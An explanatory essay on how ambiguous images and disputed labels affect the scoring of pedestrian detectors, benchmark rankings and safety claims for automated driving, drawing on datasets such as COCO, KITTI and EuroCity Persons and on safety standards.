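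Many of the missing boxes are also not mistakes under the original rules. COCO lets annotators draw one box around a crowd or a pile of fruit, but the relabelling counted each person and each piece of fruit. On KITTI, all but 6,650 of the 22,710 missing objects are in regions that the original annotators left blank on purpose.

The new labels are also incomplete. In COCO, 3,057 of the original boxes had no counterpart among the new ones, and 2,037 of these were judged in a manual review to be real objects that the relabelling had missed.

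Penquitt and colleagues report that under 1% of objects in each dataset are ambiguous. However, they count an object as ambiguous only if two or more answers tie for the most votes. Half the COCO objects had exactly 11 votes, which can't split evenly between two answers, so even a six-to-five split counts as clear.

### What happened to the rankings

Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings of the six detectors they tested as largely stable. This is fair for COCO and Pascal VOC, where only neighbouring detectors changed places, but the leading detector changed on the other two datasets. On KITTI, Grounding DINO rose from fourth to first. On Cityscapes, it rose from fourth to second and RT-DETR fell from first to third, although less than two points separated the top three on the new labels.

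On COCO, replacing the original labels with the new ones lowered the scores of four of the six detectors by about four or five points, but ambiguity was not the main cause. Scoring the detectors only against objects with a share above 0.8, instead of all those above 0.5, raises every detector's average precision by between 0.9 and 1.5 points and leaves their order unchanged. Doubtful objects probably mattered less here because the detectors responded to them in similar ways, whereas A and B in the example respond so differently that these objects reverse their ranking.

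### Five ways to score a disputed object

A tester who has identified the ambiguous cases still has to decide how to score them. Suppose ten annotators voted on each of the 1,000 objects in the example. They were unanimous on the 950 determinate cases and split six to four for "pedestrian" on the other 50. Each detector either outputs a pedestrian box with full certainty or outputs none. Five scoring methods then give these error scores:

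| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Forced labels: only the majority answer is right | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Several accepted labels: either answer is right on the 50 | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Soft score: average distance from the votes | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Costs weighted by disagreement | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Exclusion of the 50 | 1.1% | 2.3% |

B comes out ahead only with forced labels. With these labels, nobody has to judge which cases are ambiguous, so nobody can abuse that judgment. But a detector also gets credit for guessing the way the annotators guessed.

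Accepting several labels works well when several are true. One of the ImageNet photographs shows a desk with a mouse and a monitor, and a classifier should get credit for naming any of them. The classifier that Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed answered "desktop computer", which was still wrong because no computer was visible. Accepting several labels also works for the man with one foot on his scooter, if the labelling guide has no rule for him. It works less well for the distant shape, which is either a person or a post, because a detector would get full credit for either answer.

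A soft score measures the distance between the detector's probabilities and the annotators' votes. With two classes, this is the difference between the detector's probability of "pedestrian" and the share of annotators who chose it. If six in ten annotators chose "pedestrian", a detector that is certain of "pedestrian" has a distance of 0.4, one that is certain of the opposite has 0.6, and one that gives a probability of 0.6 has zero. Penquitt and colleagues build such distances into average similarity, a score for whole images that compares every unmatched box with a label of pure background. On COCO, this changes the order of the detectors again. YOLOv8-L is second by average precision on the new labels but fourth by average similarity, so it finds objects well but its probabilities fit the annotators' votes less closely.

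The fourth method keeps a single right answer but charges less for an error when annotators disagreed. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, propose a weight based on the votes for and against a label:

Δ = log((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1))

The sign of Δ gives the right answer, and its size gives the cost of getting it wrong. The classifier's score, which they call normalized excess cost, is the share of the total possible cost that it incurs:

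NEC = (sum of |Δ| over the errors) / (sum of |Δ| over all examples)

An error on an example with a 10–0 vote has a weight of log 11, or 2.40. With a 6–4 vote, the weight is log(7/5), or 0.34, about a seventh as much. If every example has the same weight, the score is the ordinary error rate.

Kang and Mussmann found that errors tended to fall on examples with low misclassification costs. A simple classifier of toxic online comments had an error rate of 5.3% and a normalized excess cost of 1.8%. For a classifier of turkey injuries in barn-camera photographs, the figures were 6.7% and 4.2%. Several ways of emphasising high-cost examples in training gave inconsistent benefits or none.

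Soft scores reward a model for matching the annotators' uncertainty, while a cost-weighted score measures only whether the model chose the right answer and gives that choice more weight when more annotators agreed. That seems closer to what a user of a content filter wants. It has a serious weakness for pedestrian detection, because the penalty for an error depends only on how much the annotators agreed. If hasty annotators split five to five over the woman in the dark coat, Δ is zero and there is no penalty for missing her. If nine of the ten overlook her, the "right" answer is that nobody is there, and a detector that finds her receives a penalty of 1.61.

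Excluding ambiguous cases is the simplest way to treat them separately, but it discards all information about how a detector behaves on them. Its reliability also depends on how the excluded cases are chosen. A disagreement score like the one Schwirten and colleagues used also removes recognisable heads behind parked cars.

### What pedestrian datasets leave out

Exclusion is nevertheless what the main pedestrian benchmarks use, usually by marking "ignore regions" in the images. Their rules differ.

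According to *CityPersons*, ignore regions in the Caltech benchmark cover places where the annotator can't tell whether a person is present and groups whose members can't be told apart. A detector that treated these regions as background during training had a log-average miss rate of 12.7% on Caltech, compared with 11.4% for one that avoided them.

*CityPersons* excludes posters and other human likenesses, and it doesn't count a pedestrian box as a mistake if the box matches a cyclist or someone sitting down. The standard test covers only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at most 35% hidden, so it omits many people whom any annotator would recognise.

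EuroCity Persons has the most detailed rules of the three, which its creator sets out in a doctoral thesis, Braun (2022), *Visual Detection and Pose Estimation of Vulnerable Road Users for Automated Driving*. The ignore regions cover tiny figures, doubtful figures, and groups whose members the annotators can't separate. An unmatched detection doesn't count as a false alarm if more than half of it overlaps such a region. The scoring program also ignores people behind glass and people who are sitting or lying down. Posters and reflections get no ignore region, unlike in *CityPersons*.

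EuroCity Persons lets testers choose how to treat riders. Under the default setting, a pedestrian box on a rider earns neither credit nor penalty. If the reference label for the man on the scooter is "rider", a detector that calls him a pedestrian is therefore not penalized. But if the label is "pedestrian" and the detector calls him a rider, he presumably still counts as a missed pedestrian.

Braun also compares the number of ignore regions in several datasets:

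| Dataset | Labelled pedestrians | Ignore regions | Regions per 100 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 289,395 | 57,226 | 20 |
| KITTI (estimates) | 9,400 | 22,600 | 240 |
| *CityPersons* | 31,514 | 13,172 | 42 |
| EuroCity Persons, day | 183,004 | 75,673 | 41 |
| EuroCity Persons, night | 35,309 | 20,032 | 57 |

These numbers show that exclusions are too common to leave out of a test report, but they don't measure ambiguity. One region may hold a crowd, a single doubtful shape or a mannequin, and a program filled in many of the Caltech labels between hand-labelled frames. The two rows for EuroCity Persons are the easiest to compare because the same rules apply to both. Annotators excluded relatively more at night, when pictures are harder to read. A detector's miss rate at night may therefore look too good compared with its daytime miss rate, because more of the difficult figures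 were excluded.

### Choices that create or remove a miss

Excluding an object is only one of many choices that affect a failure count. Hoss lists such choices in a checklist for people who test automated driving. Several of them can turn the same output into a miss, a success or nothing at all:

- The reference sensors may cover an area that the tested car can't see, for example if the reference comes from a drone. Counting an unseen pedestrian as a miss is unfair to the software but reasonable in a test of the whole car.
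- A truck may hide a cyclist from the car. The tester can exclude him, or count a miss because the car could have tracked him from before he disappeared.
- The detector may find a pedestrian but call him a rider. The tester can record a match with the wrong class, or a miss and a false alarm.
- The detector may lose a pedestrian for one frame in the middle of a long track. At a high frame rate, the tester may decide that this doesn't matter to the driving.
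- The test may ignore everyone outside a relevant area, such as people more than 20 metres from any road.

Limiting a test to a relevant area can exclude people who matter, such as Hoss's example of a pedestrian outside the area who is running towards the intersection. A tester can delete the pedestrian from the reference data, keep him there but skip him in the matching, or count him as a miss and remove him in a later analysis. The last option makes the exclusion easiest to trace, because anyone with the intermediate results can put him back.

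Hoss applies the checklist to an earlier study he did with colleagues and marks the details they hadn't published. One is that they had removed every moment at which an object was even slightly hidden from the tested sensor. This may have been sensible for their purpose of modeling position errors, but readers of the original paper couldn't have known about it.

Hoss argues that testers can't define misses and false alarms objectively, because human labellers have to use judgment and no specification can cover every road user they might meet. Even the detailed instructions for nuScenes, another driving dataset, ask annotators to use their "best judgment" about some boxes. Hoss thinks testers should therefore aim for a transparent definition, and that miss counts can't reliably support a safety argument without one.

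### Deciding on exclusions before the test

The most important safeguard is for reviewers to decide which cases to exclude before anyone sees the detector's output, so that they cannot excuse a case because the detector missed it. The same exclusions should apply to every detector in the comparison, because otherwise their miss rates would not be comparable.

This doesn't remove all bias, because the reviewers and the detector can both have trouble with the same dim picture. Suppose reviewers who haven't seen A's output wrongly mark as ambiguous 5% of the 940 determinate pedestrians A found and 30% of the ten it missed. That leaves 893 successes and seven misses, so A's miss rate is 7/900, or 0.78%, instead of 1.05%. Giving the reviewers more time and asking them to state which fact is missing from the picture should reduce the error.

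Sometimes a tester finds a real label error only because a detector disagreed with the label. The tester should correct the label and rescore every detector, but should also check a random sample of the cases where the detector and the label agreed. If 1% of A's 970 successes were boxes around posts that an annotator had mislabelled as "person", A would have about ten false alarms that a review of its misses could not find.

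The tester should also publish the number of exclusions and the reason for each. Unlike a single total, separate counts for doubtful shapes, gaps in the labelling guide and figures below the size limit show whether the test needs sharper images or a better guide.

Finally, the tester should report the miss rate with and without the ambiguous cases. For A, the rates are 3.0% and 1.05%, with 50 exclusions. If the developer then reclassifies eight determinate misses as ambiguous, the rates become 3.0% and 0.21%, with 58 exclusions. The first rate stays the same because reclassifying a miss doesn't remove it from the full test. A reader can see that the whole improvement comes from the eight new exclusions and ask to look at those images. For B, the rates are 2.5% and 2.32%. B has the lower miss rate on the full test, but A has the lower rate once the ambiguous cases are excluded, so the choice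 between them depends on what the developer wants a detector to do with a shape that nobody can identify.

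## What ambiguity does to safety requirements and claims

A developer choosing between detectors A and B needs to know what a detector should do with a shape that nobody can identify. She would look in the safety requirements, which state what the system must do for the car to be acceptably safe. But the people who write such requirements often assume that every image has one right label.

### Correct labels for all pedestrians

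SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. Its developers published it with a full *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) includes this data requirement: "All pedestrians present in the data samples shall be correctly labeled."

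For the woman in the dark coat, this is easy to check. The label "pedestrian" satisfies the requirement, and leaving her out violates it. For the distant shape, the requirement is also either satisfied or violated, but nobody can tell which from the image. The man with one foot on his scooter is different. If the labelling guide has no label for him, then "rider" neither satisfies the requirement nor violates it, because nothing settles whether he is one of the pedestrians it covers. (An epistemicist would reply that it does one or the other and nobody can know which.)

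The poster seen from close up causes no such trouble, because there is no pedestrian in the picture and the requirement holds however the annotator labels the poster. The requirement also holds for the wooden post labelled "person", for the same reason, although the requirement's writers presumably wanted to rule out that error.

SMIRK avoids most of these problems because the simulator creates both the scene and the labels. The system's operational design domain has clear daylight, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is always one of eight figures from the simulator's catalogue, none with a scooter. The simulator correctly labels even a figure a few pixels tall because it placed the figure there, but the correct label doesn't make the detector's image any clearer.

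Borg and colleagues took most of their requirements from an earlier research project on pedestrian crossings. Anyone who reuses these requirements for a camera on a real street will have trouble complying. For example, every box must contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that does. If only a pedestrian's hand on a car roof is visible, annotators can't check either condition.

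SMIRK's safety case follows a method from *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021). They warn of a "semantic gap" between what people intend a component to do and the explicit requirements developers build and test it against. The gap widens when a machine takes over perception from a person. A human driver can give the man on the scooter plenty of room without deciding what to call him, but a detector's developer has to specify a class for him.

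Hawkins and colleagues also warn that judgments about label quality are partly subjective. They cite a medical study in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after the researchers replaced the majority vote of three retinal specialists with labels the same specialists had settled by adjudication. If a safety target is close to the measured error rate, the labelling procedure alone could determine whether the system passes.

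Their guidance includes a sample rule that annotators record a partly hidden pedestrian's position as the point of the body closest to the road. The rule defines the point to mark but doesn't help annotators find it when it's hidden. For example, if only a person's head shows above a parked car, a hidden foot may be closer to the road.

### Braking if and only if there is a pedestrian

SMIRK's main safety requirement is to brake "if and only if collision with a pedestrian on collision course is imminent". Suppose the distant shape is straight ahead and could be a person or a post. Braking violates the requirement if the shape is a post, and driving on violates it if the shape is a person, so no software can satisfy the requirement in both cases using that image alone.

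Such images are likely to occur at the distances where SMIRK starts to act. SMIRK checks the camera image when the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, which at its top speed of 70 km/h corresponds to a distance of 78 metres. Given the camera's resolution and angle of view, an adult 1.75 metres tall appears about 20 pixels tall at that distance. EuroCity Persons excludes figures shorter than 20 pixels from its test. At 50 metres, the same person appears a little over 30 pixels tall.

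The numerical requirements are less strict. The detector may miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. In 99% of five-frame sequences, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one frame. The second requirement suits distant shapes better than a limit on single frames does, because the car can brake based on several frames. But it also depends on a correct label for each pedestrian.

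### Zero failures in 30,000 trials

Many safety targets are far stricter than 7%. Suppose a developer wants to claim that her system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1/10,000 and n = 30,000, the probability of no failures is 0.0498. A system with a failure rate of 1/10,000 or higher would therefore have less than a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure, so a clean record supports the claim that the failure rate is lower, at 95% confidence.

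Now suppose that 0.5% of the trials, or 150, are ambiguous and have arbitrary reference labels, which the system matches half the time. The system will have about 75 apparent failures, or 25 per 10,000, even if it never misses a person whom a careful observer could see. That is 25 times the target. More testing doesn't lower this rate, since three million trials would produce about 7,500 apparent failures. Even if only five of the 30,000 trials were ambiguous, a flawless system would have just a 3% chance of having no apparent failures.

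The harm depends on how strict the target is. An extra 0.25 percentage points would hardly matter against SMIRK's 7% limit on misses. But if the apparent failures were all false positives, they would exceed its limit of 0.1% per image.

The developer could exclude the 150 ambiguous trials. This leaves 29,850, about a hundred short of the 29,956 she needs, but she can easily run more. A harder problem to fix is that the claim would then cover only determinate inputs and leave out 0.5% of encounters, which is 50 times the claimed failure rate. The claim would still be true if the system did something dangerous in every one of those encounters, which would make its overall failure rate about 1 in 200.

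Exclusion also makes it easy to hide real failures. Suppose the system misses six clearly visible people in 30,000 trials, twice the target rate. If the developer reclassifies those six images, 0.02% of the total, as ambiguous, 29,994 trials remain with no misses, which is enough to support the claim.

Testers need to guard against both errors. A tester who counts every disagreement as a failure sets a target that no system can reach, and will reject safe systems along with dangerous ones. But if the tester accepts every claim that an input was ambiguous, a system that drives into people will be approved. Safeguards for exclusions, such as deciding on them before anyone sees the output, matter much more here than in a comparison of two detectors, because the result depends on so few images.

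The trials also have to be independent, and frames from the same encounter are not. At SMIRK's 10 frames a second, 30,000 frames last 50 minutes. If each encounter takes five seconds, the recording contains 600 encounters, and 600 encounters without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 200. One distant shape can also produce 50 ambiguous frames, so testers should count encounters rather than frames for both failures and exclusions.

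### Separate rules for clear and unclear cases

A requirement doesn't have to prescribe one output for every image. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) examines ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for hazards caused by malfunctions, which assumes that developers can specify a component's safety requirements completely. Salay and Czarnecki doubt that this is possible for pedestrian recognition, because people learn such categories partly from examples. They estimate that about half of the standard's recommended verification and testing methods don't apply without a specification, even if people can interpret how the software works.

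They propose writing down as much of the specification as possible. For a detector F that answers yes or no about an input x, a partial specification can combine a sufficient condition with a necessary one:

if x meets the sufficient condition, then F(x) = yes

if F(x) = yes, then x meets the necessary condition

In their example, being a standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected, is a sufficient condition for being a pedestrian, and being less than eight feet tall is a necessary one. A detector must therefore answer yes for the standing figure and no for anything eight feet or taller. It may answer either way for the remaining inputs, whereas a complete specification would allow exactly one output for each input.

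Salay and Czarnecki accept that both conditions are only approximately right. A mannequin meets the sufficient condition without being a pedestrian, and they suggest using context to deal with figures in shop windows. They also describe a *grounding problem*. To check whether a picture shows two legs and a head, a developer needs definitions of "leg" and "head", which are as hard to specify as "pedestrian".

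The distant shape and the man on the scooter naturally belong in the remainder, but many hard cases end up there too. Someone in a wheelchair doesn't meet the sufficient condition, and neither does a woman whose legs are behind a parked car. A detector that missed all such people would comply with the partial specification. Salay and Czarnecki therefore ask for the strongest partial specification that developers can write, along with separate requirements for the training and test data.

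The remainder should also have an obligation of its own. In one of their designs, if the detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, a simple, cautious fallback rule treats any object under eight feet tall as a pedestrian. That works for the distant shape if the car can measure how far away it is, but it doesn't help the woman in the dark coat if the detector is confident that nobody is there.

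Another option is to require the car to "detect obstacles within 10 meters", which Salay and Czarnecki think developers could specify precisely and meet with sensors such as lidar and radar. The car then has to avoid the shape whether it is a person or a post. This requirement doesn't help, however, if the car can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to know which is a person.

Setting a requirement for the ambiguous cases also lets testers count those trials. Suppose the car has to slow down for any shape ahead that it can't identify. A tester can see whether it slowed without finding out what the shape was. All 30,000 trials then count again, and if there are no violations, they support a violation rate below 1 in 10,000 for the requirement as a whole. The 150 ambiguous trials alone support only a much weaker claim, that the car fails to slow for fewer than 2% of such shapes.

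### A requirement that holds on every reading

Slowing down until the next frame won't settle how to classify the man on the scooter. In a case like this, we can borrow an idea from supervaluationism and count a requirement as satisfied only if it holds on every acceptable way of drawing the line between pedestrians and riders. The requirement is violated if it fails on every one, and undecided otherwise.

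Suppose the car must leave at least 1 metre of room when it passes a pedestrian and 1.5 metres when it passes a rider. A car that leaves 1.5 metres complies whether the man counts as a pedestrian or a rider, and a car that leaves half a metre fails either way. The result is undecided only if the car leaves at least 1 metre but less than 1.5. The tester can therefore judge most of the car's behaviour without deciding which category the man belongs to.

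This works because the requirement is about what the car does. If the requirement were to output the correct class, we couldn't tell whether the detector had met it for the man on the scooter, whichever class it chose. A developer could avoid this problem by letting the detector output a broader class. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (Mori, Brown and Peters, 2023) derives classes from the German road traffic regulations. It merges categories that require the same behaviour from the car, then adds further distinctions for collision safety and perception. One of its safety categories is vulnerable road users, which commonly includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, so the man belongs to it on any reading.

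The narrower classes still matter where the law treats them differently. In an example from Mori and colleagues, vehicles must let pedestrians cross at a pedestrian crossing. If the man on the scooter is waiting there, a car that stops complies whether or not the rule covers him. But if one reading required the car to stop and another required it to keep moving, no action would satisfy both, and whoever writes the requirement would have to choose between them.

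The usual logics with a third value, "undecided", are simpler, but Fine criticised how they handle compound statements. A tester using one couldn't confirm that the man is a pedestrian or a rider, even if every acceptable rule makes him one or the other.

### Checking a detector against itself

Some requirements don't need reference labels. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) introduces Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, a formal language for stating how detected objects may change over time and in space. A program then checks recorded detections against these statements.

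Under one of Hekmatnejad and colleagues' requirements, the system must assign a class to each new object within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. In a short clip from KITTI, a detector labelled the same object "cyclist", then "pedestrian", then "cyclist" again, in frames 0.04 seconds apart. This violates the requirement whichever label is right. They report a similar problem in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe in 2018, where the car's sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the system didn't give her a consistent class and couldn't predict her path.

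The requirement is too strict for the man who steps onto his scooter and rides away. A detector that correctly changed his class from pedestrian to rider would violate it. The tester could allow one change in that direction and still catch a detector that switches back and forth.

The same method can check annotators' work. Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested the "largely occluded" labels in KITTI with the rule that if an object suddenly disappears anywhere but at the edge of the image, it must be behind another object. They found inconsistencies in 17 of 21 sequences. In one sequence of 390 images, the program picked out three frames in under two seconds. The inconsistencies may not all be label errors, because a tree without a bounding box could also hide a car.

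Every statement in this logic is either true or false, and if a region's area is unspecified, any comparison with it counts as false. "The area is below 500 pixels" is then false, but "it is not the case that the area is below 500 pixels" is true. When information is missing, whether a detector passes can therefore depend on how the requirement is worded. The logic can still express separate rules for clear and unclear cases, if the writer states which cases each rule covers.

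Passing such checks is compatible with being consistently wrong. A detector that labels the woman in the dark coat "post" in every frame never changes her class, so it complies. One that never finds her complies as well, because the requirement covers only detected objects. (Hekmatnejad and colleagues make the explicit assumption that the detector always detects objects.)

A mathematical proof has the same limitation, though it can cover far more inputs than a test. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of requiring that a detector that finds a pedestrian in an image still find one when the image content moves one pixel to the right. Proving that a detector meets this requirement for all images rules out a whole type of error, including on images nobody has recorded. But a detector that always outputs "no" also meets it. The proof doesn't establish that the requirement expresses what people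 want, that the detector is right about any particular image, or that it behaves safely where the specification allows either output.

### When the car should brake

Leaving an image out of the failure count doesn't remove the danger to whoever is in it. The earlier braking example made hitting a person 100 times as bad as a needless stop. If it is 1,000 times as bad, and p is the probability that the shape is a person, braking is better if

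1,000p > 1 − p, so p > 1/1,001

or about 0.001. The distant shape has a probability of 0.5, which is 500 times the threshold. If the 150 excluded encounters were all like it, about 75 of them would involve people, and a car that drove on each time could hit them all.

With the consequences assumed here, the braking threshold is 0.1%, so a tester should treat a shape as clearly not a person only if the chance that it is one is no higher than that. If she instead calls an image determinate whenever one label is at least 99% probable, a shape with a 0.9% chance of being a person counts as a post, even though that chance is nine times the braking threshold.

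A recognised poster of a person endangers nobody, even if annotators are unsure whether the guide requires a box around it. A detector trained on their inconsistent labels may give the poster a probability of 0.5, but that is the probability that an annotator would draw a box. A car that used this number in the formula would brake at every bus shelter with a life-size poster. The formula needs the probability that a living person is there, which is far below 0.001 for a poster seen clearly from ten metres.

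Braking for a poster can be dangerous too, as the driver of the Li Auto found when his car stopped for a truck on a billboard. Borg and colleagues treat needless braking as a hazard. They rate a missed pedestrian as more severe, but point out that the driver can still brake if SMIRK misses someone, whereas he has no chance to counteract an unwanted emergency stop. They don't say how many times worse a missed pedestrian is. If it were only 20 times as bad as an unwanted stop, the threshold would rise to about 5%.

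A single ratio is also too simple to cover all the mistakes a detector can make. Mori and colleagues note that confusing a person with a pole may be critical, while confusing a tree with a pole may not matter. The direction of the confusion also matters, since mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than the reverse.

A third response is often better than emergency braking or driving on. Suppose that slowing gently is a tenth as bad as a needless emergency stop and gives the car enough time to identify the shape and stop if it is a person. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, slowing is better than driving on when p is above 0.0001 and better than emergency braking when p is below 0.9. Slowing would be the right response to the distant shape. If the shape is too close for the car to wait, the 0.001 threshold for emergency braking applies again.

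### What the standards ask for

Czarnecki and Salay, who want safety requirements to limit the uncertainty of perception, list seven sources of it:

1. People may interpret the definition of a concept differently.
2. The situations used in development may not cover the operating environment.
3. The situation may hide what the system needs to know.
4. The sensors may not capture enough detail.
5. Labellers may disagree or make mistakes.
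6. The model may not have learned the right thing.
7. Conditions on the road may differ from those in development.

The man on the scooter falls under the first, the distant shape under the third and fourth, and the woman in the dark coat under the sixth if the detector misses her. The fifth can't be treated as a separate fault, because the first, third or fourth may cause labellers to disagree. Czarnecki and Salay also regard a low-confidence detection as a sign of a possible weakness in the model, which developers should diagnose and address, for example with more training data. But low confidence is correct for the distant shape, and training the detector to be more confident about it would make the detector worse.

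Project teams don't always keep these sources apart. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, 2025) sorts annotation errors in the car industry into 18 types, including disagreement between annotators, ambiguous instructions and wrong class labels. The list is useful for finding causes, but a supplier who had to eliminate every "error" on it might press annotators to agree about the distant shape. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), a study of annotation requirements for automated driving, recommends assessing risks early to distinguish tolerable errors from critical ones. Teams that did this would spend more effort on the distant shape than on the poster.

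ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned, for example because a sensor can't see well enough. According to Borg and colleagues, who describe a draft of the standard, developers identify the conditions that can trigger dangerous behaviour, then test known scenarios and search for unknown ones. If the remaining risk is too high, they must change the system. The distant shape fits this process well, because developers can treat poor visibility at long range as a triggering condition and respond with a better sensor or a lower speed. The man on the scooter fits better at the start of the process, when developers write the requirements.

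ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), it recommends deriving AI safety requirements from sources that include definitions of the input space and weaknesses found during operation. A developer could use the input space definition to state which images count as determinate, and the record of weaknesses to report how often ambiguous images occur on the road. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case, in which the developer could defend those choices. It is unclear whether any of the three standards has a specific rule for reference labels with no settled answer.

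The target error rate may also be missing. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that no one has done this for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions and a person has to take over on request. Whoever does it has to decide how much of the acceptable risk to allow for shapes that the car's sensors can't identify. If they set a limit of 1 in 10,000 for the detector without deciding this, one tester will apply it to all 30,000 trials and another to only 29,850.
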